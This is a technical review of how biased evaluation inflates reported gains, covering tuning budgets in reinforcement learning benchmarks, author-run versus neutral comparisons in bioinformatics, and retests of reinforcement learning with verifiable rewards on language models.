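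On this small task, using more seeds helped random search up to a point but did not fix DEHB's poor results. On harder tasks from Procgen and Brax, a suite of simulated robots, however, DEHB was the most reliable of the tools, even on new seeds.

A comparison between labs is biased when a lab reports its own method on the seeds it used for tuning but runs the baseline from published settings on fresh seeds. Only the lab's own method then benefits from settings that happened to suit the seeds. Patterson and colleagues warn that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter". Papers rarely state which seeds they used for tuning and which for the reported results, so a reader usually can't check for this bias.

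Labs often tune unequally partly because a thorough search takes so many training runs. A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values, so seven hyperparameters with three values each require 3⁷ = 2,187 runs before anyone repeats a seed. A lab may be willing to do this once, for its own method, but not for each of five baselines. IDAAC, a method for Procgen, was tuned with 810 runs. On three Procgen games, Eimer and colleagues used the tuning method DEHB to find settings with a better average rank than IDAAC's original ones in 64 runs, and slightly better even in 16. Tuning the baselines properly therefore takes fewer runs than grid search suggests, though this evidence comes from only three repeats of each search.

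### How a better-tuned Rainbow caught SimPLe

The early history of the Atari 100k benchmark shows how a stronger baseline can change a headline result. The benchmark, which covers 26 games with two to three hours of play in each, goes back to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict what the game will show next and trains its policy inside this learned simulation. After 100,000 steps, SimPLe scored 617 on Alien and 1,128 on Asterix, compared with 291 and 286 for Rainbow. With five times as much play, Rainbow passed SimPLe's scores on both games, at 829 and 1,703. These results suggested that learning a model made an agent far more efficient with its data.

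In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) of DeepMind considered this result surprising for a theoretical reason. Rainbow trains on replayed experience. If a model reproduced every stored step perfectly, and an agent used it only to imagine steps from situations it had already met, the agent would get exactly the same training data as it would from replay. A learned model makes errors, so an agent that uses one this way should not be expected to learn better than an agent that replays real experience as intensively.

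"When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?" retuned Rainbow, a model-free agent, for short training on 26 Atari games. The retuned Rainbow matched the score of SimPLe, a model-based agent, after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead after 100,000, with much less computation. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games.

This comparison was not neutral, because Hessel was the lead author of the original Rainbow paper and only Rainbow was retuned. But *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) also retuned Rainbow and found no clear winner between its version and SimPLe. Its version beat the Rainbow baseline from the SimPLe paper on every game, so much of SimPLe's original lead must have come from a weak baseline. SimPLe also took more than three weeks to train on those few hours of play.

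Neither study shows that learned models are useless. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a model should help when an agent uses it to plan ahead from its current position, which replay can't do. Model-based agents have also improved a lot since then. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 scored 1,118 on Alien and 3,377 on Frostbite, compared with 617 and 237 for SimPLe after the same amount of play. The paper also lists differences in how the methods in its table were evaluated, so these scores are not strictly comparable.

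### What five runs can show

Van Hasselt and colleagues ran five seeds, which was normal for the benchmark. With five runs each, two equally good methods will have average scores on a single game that differ by more than 0.63 standard deviations about a third of the time. Averaging over 26 games only partly reduces the effect of chance. Two equal methods would still split the games 17 to 9, or more unevenly, about one time in six.

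Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari 100k methods 100 times each on all 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a lab with fewer runs might have published. The median human-normalised score, which was the usual summary, varied so much between samples that papers with 5 to 20 runs had seriously over- or underestimated it. The five methods included both retuned Rainbows. The published medians put the 2020 version ahead of DeepMind's, but the larger sample suggests that DeepMind's may be better.

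To find out how many runs a lab would need, they compared one method, SPR, with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. By that standard, five seeds are too few to establish that retuned Rainbow is 25% better than SimPLe. The claim that the original baseline was weak is better supported, because two separate teams improved on it.

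A small sample can also shift the median systematically. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100. That is more than a third of SPR's average improvement of 0.08 over DrQ, another of the five methods. The size and direction of the shift depend on the method, so it doesn't cancel out when a lab compares two methods. The IQM has much narrower intervals and needs fewer runs, which is a large part of the case for using it.

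One apparent advance came from another kind of best-of-n. Most papers report an agent's score at the end of training, but the published results for a method called CURL relied on maximum scores. CURL's published median was higher than that of DeepMind's retuned Rainbow, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored that Rainbow the same way, it came out far above CURL.

Results on other suites were also unreliable. On six DeepMind Control tasks, most of the methods the team checked did not consistently rank above the methods they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, the team estimated how often a run of the newer method would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements, the estimate was between 50% and 70%, where 50% means no advantage. An estimate of 60% may still reflect a real but modest improvement.

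### Settings that travel as defaults

Unequal tuning gets worse when a method is tested outside the suite it was developed on. Patterson and colleagues describe a "designer's curse": inventors spend months learning how to get the best from their own method and can't know the baselines as well. Inventors usually run the baseline with default settings tuned on other tasks. To illustrate the danger, Patterson and colleagues presented a basic deep Q-learning agent as if it were new and compared it with DQN on Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task. DQN looked much worse with defaults from another environment, but it improved greatly after they retuned it for Lunar Lander.

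The normal model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Let r be the correlation between how well a configuration does on one suite and how well it does on another. A baseline whose inventors picked the best of n configurations at home can then expect to be only r × cₙ standard deviations above its average on the new suite. The new method, tuned there with the same budget, is cₙ above. The expected gap between two equally good methods is

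(1 − r) × cₙ

Both labs ran 50 trials, but only the new method's lab tuned on the suite used for the comparison. As a result, the new method wins by about 1.1 standard deviations if r = 0.5, and by 2.25 if r = 0.

The same effect favors the second lab's method when that lab runs the comparison on its own suite. Each method then wins on its own lab's suite, as in the two-lab example near the start, although here there is no real interaction between method and suite. Only tuning both methods on both suites would separate this effect from a real interaction, and the MR.Q comparison did not do that.

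The bias can also favour the baseline. Many labs may have spent years tuning a popular baseline on a standard suite, so a promising new method tuned with only a handful of trials can look worse than it is. Patterson and colleagues warn that inflated baselines can lead researchers to discard useful ideas.

How well hyperparameter settings transfer depends on whether they need to perform well on average or in each environment. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) ran 256 configurations of PPO with ten seeds each in 21 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Results from five of these environments predicted a configuration's average rank over all 21 with a correlation of 0.95. This test favours a high correlation, because the team chose the five environments that predicted best and the average includes them. A configuration that is good on average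 can also be far from the best in a given environment. Usually two to four hyperparameters had a noticeable effect, but which ones did varied between environments.

*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tested how well settings transfer between small tasks based on Agar.io, a game in which a cell grows by eating pellets. DQN's peak performance barely dropped when it used settings from another task, but no single setting was robust across all the tasks. The study had compute for only three seeds per configuration, which it describes as too few for an accurate estimate. Transferring settings between suites should be harder, since these tasks are all versions of one game.

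Omi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing hyperparameters for six offline methods in 25 environments. With the defaults of d3rlpy, a widely used library, the interquartile mean (IQM) was 0.47. It rose to 0.70 with new defaults, which used the median value of each hyperparameter across the best configurations in other environments. Tuning for each environment raised it to 0.93.

Good transferred settings therefore recovered half of what tuning could add, and the other half was specific to the environment. A lab that tunes its own method and gives the baseline carefully transferred settings could still show a gain of 0.23 from tuning alone. If it left the baseline at the library defaults, it could show 0.46, or nearly double the baseline's score. Real defaults may transfer less well than the settings tested here, because Omi and colleagues could draw on many environments and a method's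 inventor often has only one suite.

They also checked the library's default values one hyperparameter at a time. For each environment, they identified the range where most of the good values lay. Depending on the method, the library default fell inside that range 33% to 63% of the time, compared with 52% to 63% for a value drawn at random from the search range.

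## Do methods score higher in their own authors' papers than in independent tests?

If a lab's choices of suite, code and tuning favour its own method, the method should do worse on average when other people test it. Biostatisticians have checked this more directly than anyone in reinforcement learning. In their field too, a paper that introduces a new way of analysing data normally includes a table comparing it with older ones.

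### How often authors win their own comparisons

*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which computational biologists assessed their own methods. None of the papers presented its method as good but not the best. Journals and referees often require authors to compare their own methods with rival ones, which is the trap in the title. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two performance measures. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

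*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) searched seven journals in bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning and found 55 papers from 2010 to 2012 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and all 43 rated it at least as good as its rivals. Slightly more than a third claimed that it was better in general. The other 12 papers compared only existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

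People rarely write up a method that loses, so published papers would contain mostly winners even if every table were fair. A perfect record therefore doesn't prove that the authors exaggerated. To find out whether the tables are too favourable, someone has to check how the same methods score in other people's papers.

### The same pairs, tested again

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* for one narrow task, cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They noted whether each new method beat an older one in the paper that introduced it, then looked for later papers that compared the same two methods and whose authors had invented neither. A paper introducing a third method counted as neutral between the first two. Because both groups of papers compared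 the same pairs of methods, general progress in the field can't explain a difference between their results.

| Unit counted | Newer method wins in the paper introducing it | Newer method wins in neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer methods won more often than not even in independent tests (counting ties as half a win), so the field did make progress. But their success rate was 22 to 30 percentage points lower than in their own authors' papers.

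Buchka and colleagues surveyed only 27 papers and did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and sometimes had to pick a winner from an unclear graph. The counts also don't reflect the size of each win. They could not calculate confidence intervals because the same methods and papers keep recurring.

Part of the drop may come simply from which results get into print. Suppose new methods are on average no better than old ones, and that every author tests fairly but publishes only wins. A method's result in a test is its true advantage plus an error that depends on the data sets used. If both are normally distributed, the chance that a published method wins again in a second, independent test is

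1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the results of the two tests. If the true advantages and the errors vary equally, ρ is 0.5 and the chance is two-thirds. The authors would then win 100% of the comparisons in their own papers and 67% of the later ones, which is not far from the first row of the table, without anyone having favoured their own method. The survey is therefore good evidence that introducing papers overstate a method's advantage, but it can't tell us how much of this comes from the way authors run their tests. A reader choosing a method from those papers is misled either way.

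Treating a third method's developers as neutral between the first two also has an informal precedent. The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks about programs that align short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second, and the blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a stake in which program came first, but much less in which came second. They weren't perfectly neutral, though, because someone introducing a new program benefits most when the strongest existing one scores badly.

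### Exchanging the tests

Surveys can only use existing comparisons, but Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) made new ones in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They took two methods for the same job, reproduced the results in each paper, and ran each method on the tests that the other's authors had designed. This is the two-lab example from the beginning, with real methods.

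The team studied methods for two tasks. PINSPlus and NEMO sort cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. For SFMEB and MBCdeg, the team used the tests on simulated data.

| Method | On its own authors' tests | On the rival's tests |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly first of 4 methods | Fourth and sixth of 8 on two of the measures |
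| NEMO | First or joint first on two of 4 measures | First of 4 methods |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, with some failures | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse in tests outside their own papers. The team also swapped the data, the competing methods and, for the cancer pair, the scoring rules one at a time. Swapping the data had the largest effect.

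A method can do well in one test and poorly in another even when the data sets have the same names. The PINSPlus paper used 34 cancer data sets from a public archive, including all ten cancer types in NEMO's tests. In its version of those ten, PINSPlus found patient groups with significantly different survival for nine. In the version that the NEMO team prepared, PINSPlus was among the worst methods on survival. The main cause seems to be that the two teams handled missing values differently and kept different numbers of variables.

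Four methods are too few to estimate how common such drops are. The four methods may also be unrepresentative. The team used only these because most papers it considered had not published working code for their results, and authors who publish such code may be more careful than most.

SFMEB's paper contained an error that favored competing methods. The paper measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but a default option in the software flipped some scores, so that 0.3 became 0.7. This raised only competitors' scores, so correcting the error made SFMEB's lead on its own tests larger than the paper had reported.

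### 288 ways to analyse one benchmark

Even a neutral benchmark leaves its authors many choices. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) took the results of an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival and analysed them again in every way they considered reasonable. They varied four things:

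- which data sets to count (all 18, or one of eight subsets with 8 to 10 each, such as those with many patients)
- which of two accuracy measures to use
- how to fill in a score when a method crashed (four options)
- how to combine the scores (four options, including the mean and the median)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four more came second at best. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Ten of the 13 methods came last or tied for last at least once.

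Researchers are unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so the team also simulated a more realistic process. Starting from the original analysis, they made the four choices one at a time, each time keeping the option that most helped a particular method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The accuracy measure and the selection of data sets mattered most. Castro similarly found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow on Atari can change with the subset of games.

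Ranks exaggerate small differences, and some rankings were easier to get than others. One method came first or second in about half of the 288 combinations, which is decent evidence in its favour. Still, an author can improve a method's rank without new experiments by making two defensible changes after seeing the results.

### Old recommenders, set up properly

The other way to win is to compare with a weak baseline. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, examined five years of apparent progress on MovieLens 10M, a standard set of film ratings. Methods have to predict ratings they have not seen, and the score is the root mean squared error, so lower is better:

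RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Matrix factorization is a common baseline for predicting film ratings. It gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the products to predict a rating. Papers introducing newer methods had reported poor scores for it.

| Method | Error as published | Error when rerun |
|---|---|---|
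| Matrix factorization, simple training | 0.803 and 0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| The same, with extra information known to help since about 2009 | – | 0.7485 |
| Best newer method (2017) | 0.7634 | – |

The Bayesian version had been one of the worst methods but now matched the best. Adding data on the time of each rating, which films each person had watched and who had watched each film lowered the error by another 0.015. The newer methods had lowered it by 0.018 between 2013 and 2017.

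Statistical tests would not have revealed that the Bayesian baseline was set up incorrectly, because the standard deviation describes how much results vary within one setup. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for this baseline, but setting it up properly changed its error by 0.056.

The rerun was not neutral, since Koren had invented some of the older refinements that performed best. Rendle and colleagues did not rerun the newer methods, which they accept might improve with more careful tuning. So the study refutes the claim that the newer methods had beaten matrix factorization by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that the older methods are better.

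The Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009, rewarded low error regardless of method, so teams kept improving plain matrix factorization. They lowered its error from 0.9094 to 0.8985, a slightly larger improvement than the contest's best overall score showed between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Researchers had no similar reason to improve the method on MovieLens, because a better score for an old method is hard to publish.

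Readers usually can't tell whether a baseline was tested fairly. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) checked 56 papers on predicting or locating faults in programs, all from leading conferences between 2019 and 2022. While 73% of the papers discussed tuning the new model, 78% gave no information about tuning the baselines. The ranges of settings searched for the baselines were missing in 94%, and no paper listed the best settings found for them. Some researchers may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, but they documented their own models much better. Of the 36 papers with working code, all but one included the full code for the new model, while three-quarters left out the code for the baselines.

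### How honest authors end up ahead

Methods can score higher in their own authors' papers without anyone cheating. Authors know their own method best and notice when it goes wrong. Buchka and colleagues point out that authors look for a bug when their new method does surprisingly badly, but welcome the same result for a competitor and report it.

Authors also tend to stop tuning once their own method is ahead, which feels to them like finishing the job. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a lab tries five configurations of the baseline, then keeps trying configurations of its own method until one beats the best baseline score. The chance that it succeeds within n trials is n/(n + 5), because each of the n + 5 scores is equally likely to be the highest. With 20 trials, the chance is 80%.

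Authors can also have good reasons for choosing tasks that suit their method. NEMO can handle patients with some measurements missing, so its authors tested it on such patients. SFMEB doesn't need a correction step that can go wrong on uneven data, so its authors included uneven data. Such tests help readers only if they also learn where the method stops being useful, and papers introducing a method cover this less often than neutral benchmarks do. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* surveyed papers on single-cell analysis and found that 54% of those devoted to benchmarking examined which tasks a method suited, compared with 28% of those introducing a method. For trade-offs between different aspects of performance, the figures were 50% and 18%.

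### When the independent tester gets it wrong

A method may also score lower in an independent test because the testers ran it badly. Nießl and colleagues raise this possibility about their own exchange of tests. They mostly kept each method's original settings, whereas PINSPlus's developers might have rescaled the unfamiliar data first.

A bad reimplementation can be off by far more than any of the gaps above. *Learning from reproducing computational results* tried to check a claim that a new method beat a traditional one. It had the new method's code but had to reimplement the traditional method, and the reimplementation's error was several orders of magnitude worse than the published figure. The paper could confirm which method was better but not by how much.

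Neutral testers can also get the order wrong, as they did on MovieLens. Researchers proposing newer methods had no stake in which version of matrix factorization was better, but their published figures put the Bayesian version behind one of the simple ones (0.8197 against 0.803, where lower is better). The careful rerun reversed the order.

Mistakes like these probably affect the 64% in the methylation survey as well. If testers run both methods carelessly, the results become more random and the newer method's success rate moves towards 50%. If they know the newer method less well, the rate falls further. The fair figure could therefore lie between 64% and 95%. But most users aren't experts either, so a method that works only when its inventors run it has a real weakness, which tests by non-experts expose.

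Sometimes scores differ because the test has changed, and neither side is at fault. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) retrained Rainbow under stricter recommended rules and found it failed on many more games than in its original results. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), baselines scored differently than in the paper that introduced Meta-World, a suite of robot tasks, because the suite's developers had since rewritten many of the reward functions.

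### The missing count in reinforcement learning

I searched for a similar count in reinforcement learning and found none. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It reviews how 75 papers on cooperating agents evaluate their methods, and its public data could be a starting point for one.

Some methods' reported gains have shrunk in later tests. DrQ, which trains on altered copies of the screen images, had a reported gain of 82% over DeepMind's retuned Rainbow on Atari 100k. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) instead compared DrQ with the algorithm it was built on, a 2016 variant of DQN, using DrQ's own hyperparameters. The gain shrank to 11%. The older algorithm was 15% better than the version of DrQ reimplemented by Agarwal's team.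 But researchers tend to look into results they already doubt, so adding up such cases would exaggerate the problem.

A proper count would start from pairs of methods, as the methylation survey did, and use later papers whose authors invented neither method and reran both. This rules out the many reinforcement learning papers that copy their baseline scores. The remaining papers would also have to use the same version of the suite and the same evaluation rules. *ChainerRL* (2019), which presents a library of reimplemented algorithms, compares its scores with the published ones, but evaluation rules varied between papers. Its developers had to email authors to clear up details, and some comparisons remained impossible.

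Scores alone are not enough to separate the causes of a drop. The tuning budget for each method would show whether one had an advantage, and scores from individual runs would show whether the drop was larger than noise. Results on both the home suite and another suite would help to distinguish a weak baseline from a method that does well only on its home suite. If the inventors also ran their method on the new tests, the difference between their score and the neutral team's would show how much of the drop was due to who ran the tests.

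## Do gains from reinforcement learning on language models survive a change of model or test?

Independent researchers have retested published gains from reinforcement learning on language models, but comparable retests are still missing for games and robots. Many of the language-model gains shrank, and some of the largest depended on the choice of starting model.

The method in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A language model writes an answer to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming. A program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Preference training, by contrast, rewards answers that people like.) Training then raises the probability of answers like those that earned a 1. Many teams use GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value network. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each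 one

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then updates the model much as PPO does, with the same clipping.

Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves at a single attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

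pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that has a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16. A higher pass@1 may therefore mean only that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally.

The home suite here is a base model together with a few mathematics tests, because a lab can fit a method to the model as easily as to the tests. A base model has been trained only to predict text. RLVR researchers often choose Qwen2.5 or its mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. Common tests are MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and American contests such as AIME 2024, which has 30.

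### Retesting under one set of rules

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, which here fixes the random choice of words in the answers. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 percentage points. The test is so small that one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, also moved scores by up to 15 points. One model's score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. The published scores the team collected came from 1 to 64 passes through the test.

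The team then retested published models on six mathematics tests, using the same software for all of them and the best sampling settings for each method. They averaged scores over ten seeds on the three smallest tests and over three seeds on the others. The table gives pass@1 in percent for some of the models, with each starting model above the versions trained from it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
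|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (start) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (start) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

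R1-Distill is a small Qwen model trained on worked solutions from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning then added little in most cases. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for any of the three versions. Among the methods that started from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains, of about 8 points on each of the two AIME tests.

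Methods that started from base models did better, especially on MATH-500, but their gains on AIME 2024 often failed to carry over to AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, while Oat-Zero gained 7.3 and 0.1. The team attributes this to overfitting. All the methods were tested on the same 30 new problems, so their failures are weaker evidence than independent failures would be. But training could still raise scores on the new problems. OpenThinker, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, gained about 18 points over its starting model on each test.

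Among the methods that started from base models, only Open-Reasoner-Zero also consistently beat Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it did so on all six tests, but in their results it trails on Minerva, 31.6 to 34.9.

They conclude that supervised training on worked solutions generalises better than reinforcement learning. However, the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned through reinforcement learning. The conclusion is therefore more useful as advice for someone with a small model and access to a strong one than as a comparison of the two kinds of training.

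### Rewarding a model by coin toss

If a gain comes from the reward, it should disappear when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
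| The correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | 73.5 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any answer written in a box | +13.8 | 63.2 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2024, they raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

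The effect also depended on the base model. Random and wrong rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes lowered their scores. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods on a range of models. One trains on the model's own majority answers to the test questions, and the other on a single worked example. Both methods matched the gains from correct rewards on Qwen models, but often produced no gain on other families.

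These results make Qwen a poor model for testing a new reward. If a lab reports that its reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, it hasn't yet shown that the reward works better than a random one. Shao and colleagues say in their February 2026 revision that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any real improvement in ability.

### Where the gains come from

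Random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already inclined to write, because of clipping. These rewards push the probability of each word up as often as down, but once the probability is more than 20% away from its old value, clipping ignores pushes further away and still counts pushes back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through two cases. A word with an old probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so the effects of the two limits roughly cancel. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and the word becomes more likely on balance.

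Two experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, and scores rose or fell by chance from one seed to another. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option the starting policy already preferred, while REINFORCE, an older and more basic algorithm, did not. The surprising result therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the model.

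To explain the gains, Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this on 65% of MATH-500 problems and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. The team also induced code without any training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but cut a Llama model's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code isn't the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

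Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. They showed models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue it.

| Test | Model | Completed the problem word for word |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% |

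Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the whole question. This interaction between model and test exists before anyone applies a training method. The AIME results in the retest may therefore not show that LIMR and Oat-Zero themselves overfitted to AIME 2024, since they started from a model that had probably already seen some of that test's problems.

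To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues trained and tested models on randomly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues regard this as proof that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. It is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but the problems in the new test are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless there. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized answers can't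 explain. New competition problems would be a better test, and AIME 2025 comes closest to that. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared there too, although its problems are also harder than most of those in MATH-500.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens (words and pieces of words). The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with the string. Memory of particular questions is unlikely to explain the difference, because the strings contained no real problem to recall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, adds a third explanation, that the gains come from the strength of the model and that the bias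 from clipping is too small to matter. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

### A baseline that started too low

The measured gain from training depends on the starting model's score as well as the trained model's. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below its score in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when it was properly tested. Better prompts, sampling settings and ways of extracting answers could have raised the score as much as training did in those cases.

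Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. From the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards would fall from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from rewards decided by coin toss would fall from 21.4 to 6.5. Rewarding any boxed answer took the model to 63.2%, which would be a loss of 1.1 points. The opening sentence about Python took it to 64.4%. Both scores are very close to what the model could already do under a better test setup, and neither method used any information about correct answers.

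This subtraction isn't quite fair, because the scores before and after training come from different test setups. A better setup might also have raised the trained models' scores, which would leave more of the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues had the same problem, so their essay shows that the reported gains are unreliable but not how large the true ones are. Measuring the true gains requires scoring the models before and after training in the same way. Prabhu was also a senior author of the standardised retest, so the essay and the retest are not independent sources for the higher baseline.

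Differences in prompts alone can explain a lot of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse when the question was wrapped in the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the model's score without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise notes that leaving out the instruction to box the answer can substantially change Qwen-Math's score before training.

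Using a base model as the baseline raises a deeper problem. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that such a model has learned to write a likely continuation, which need not be correct. For example, it can imitate a textbook that shows a wrong answer to explain the mistake. Some of the gain from any later training may therefore come from getting the model to attempt a correct answer.

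### Better answers or better formatting

A program usually has to find the final answer in the model's text before it can mark it. If training changes where the model puts the answer, the score can rise even though the answers stay the same. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this by marking the same outputs twice. One set of programs came from public code, and most of these looked first or only for an answer in a box. Lyu's own program accepted a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text. The part of the gain due to formatting is then

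format gain = gain with the public program − gain with the program that reads both

On 500 school science questions, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points when measured with a program that read only boxed answers, but by 9.8 points with Lyu's program, which didn't require a box. The other 20.8 points came from formatting. Across four pairs of base and trained models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, switching to Lyu's program cut the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so formatting accounted for 82% of the original gain. When other language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%.

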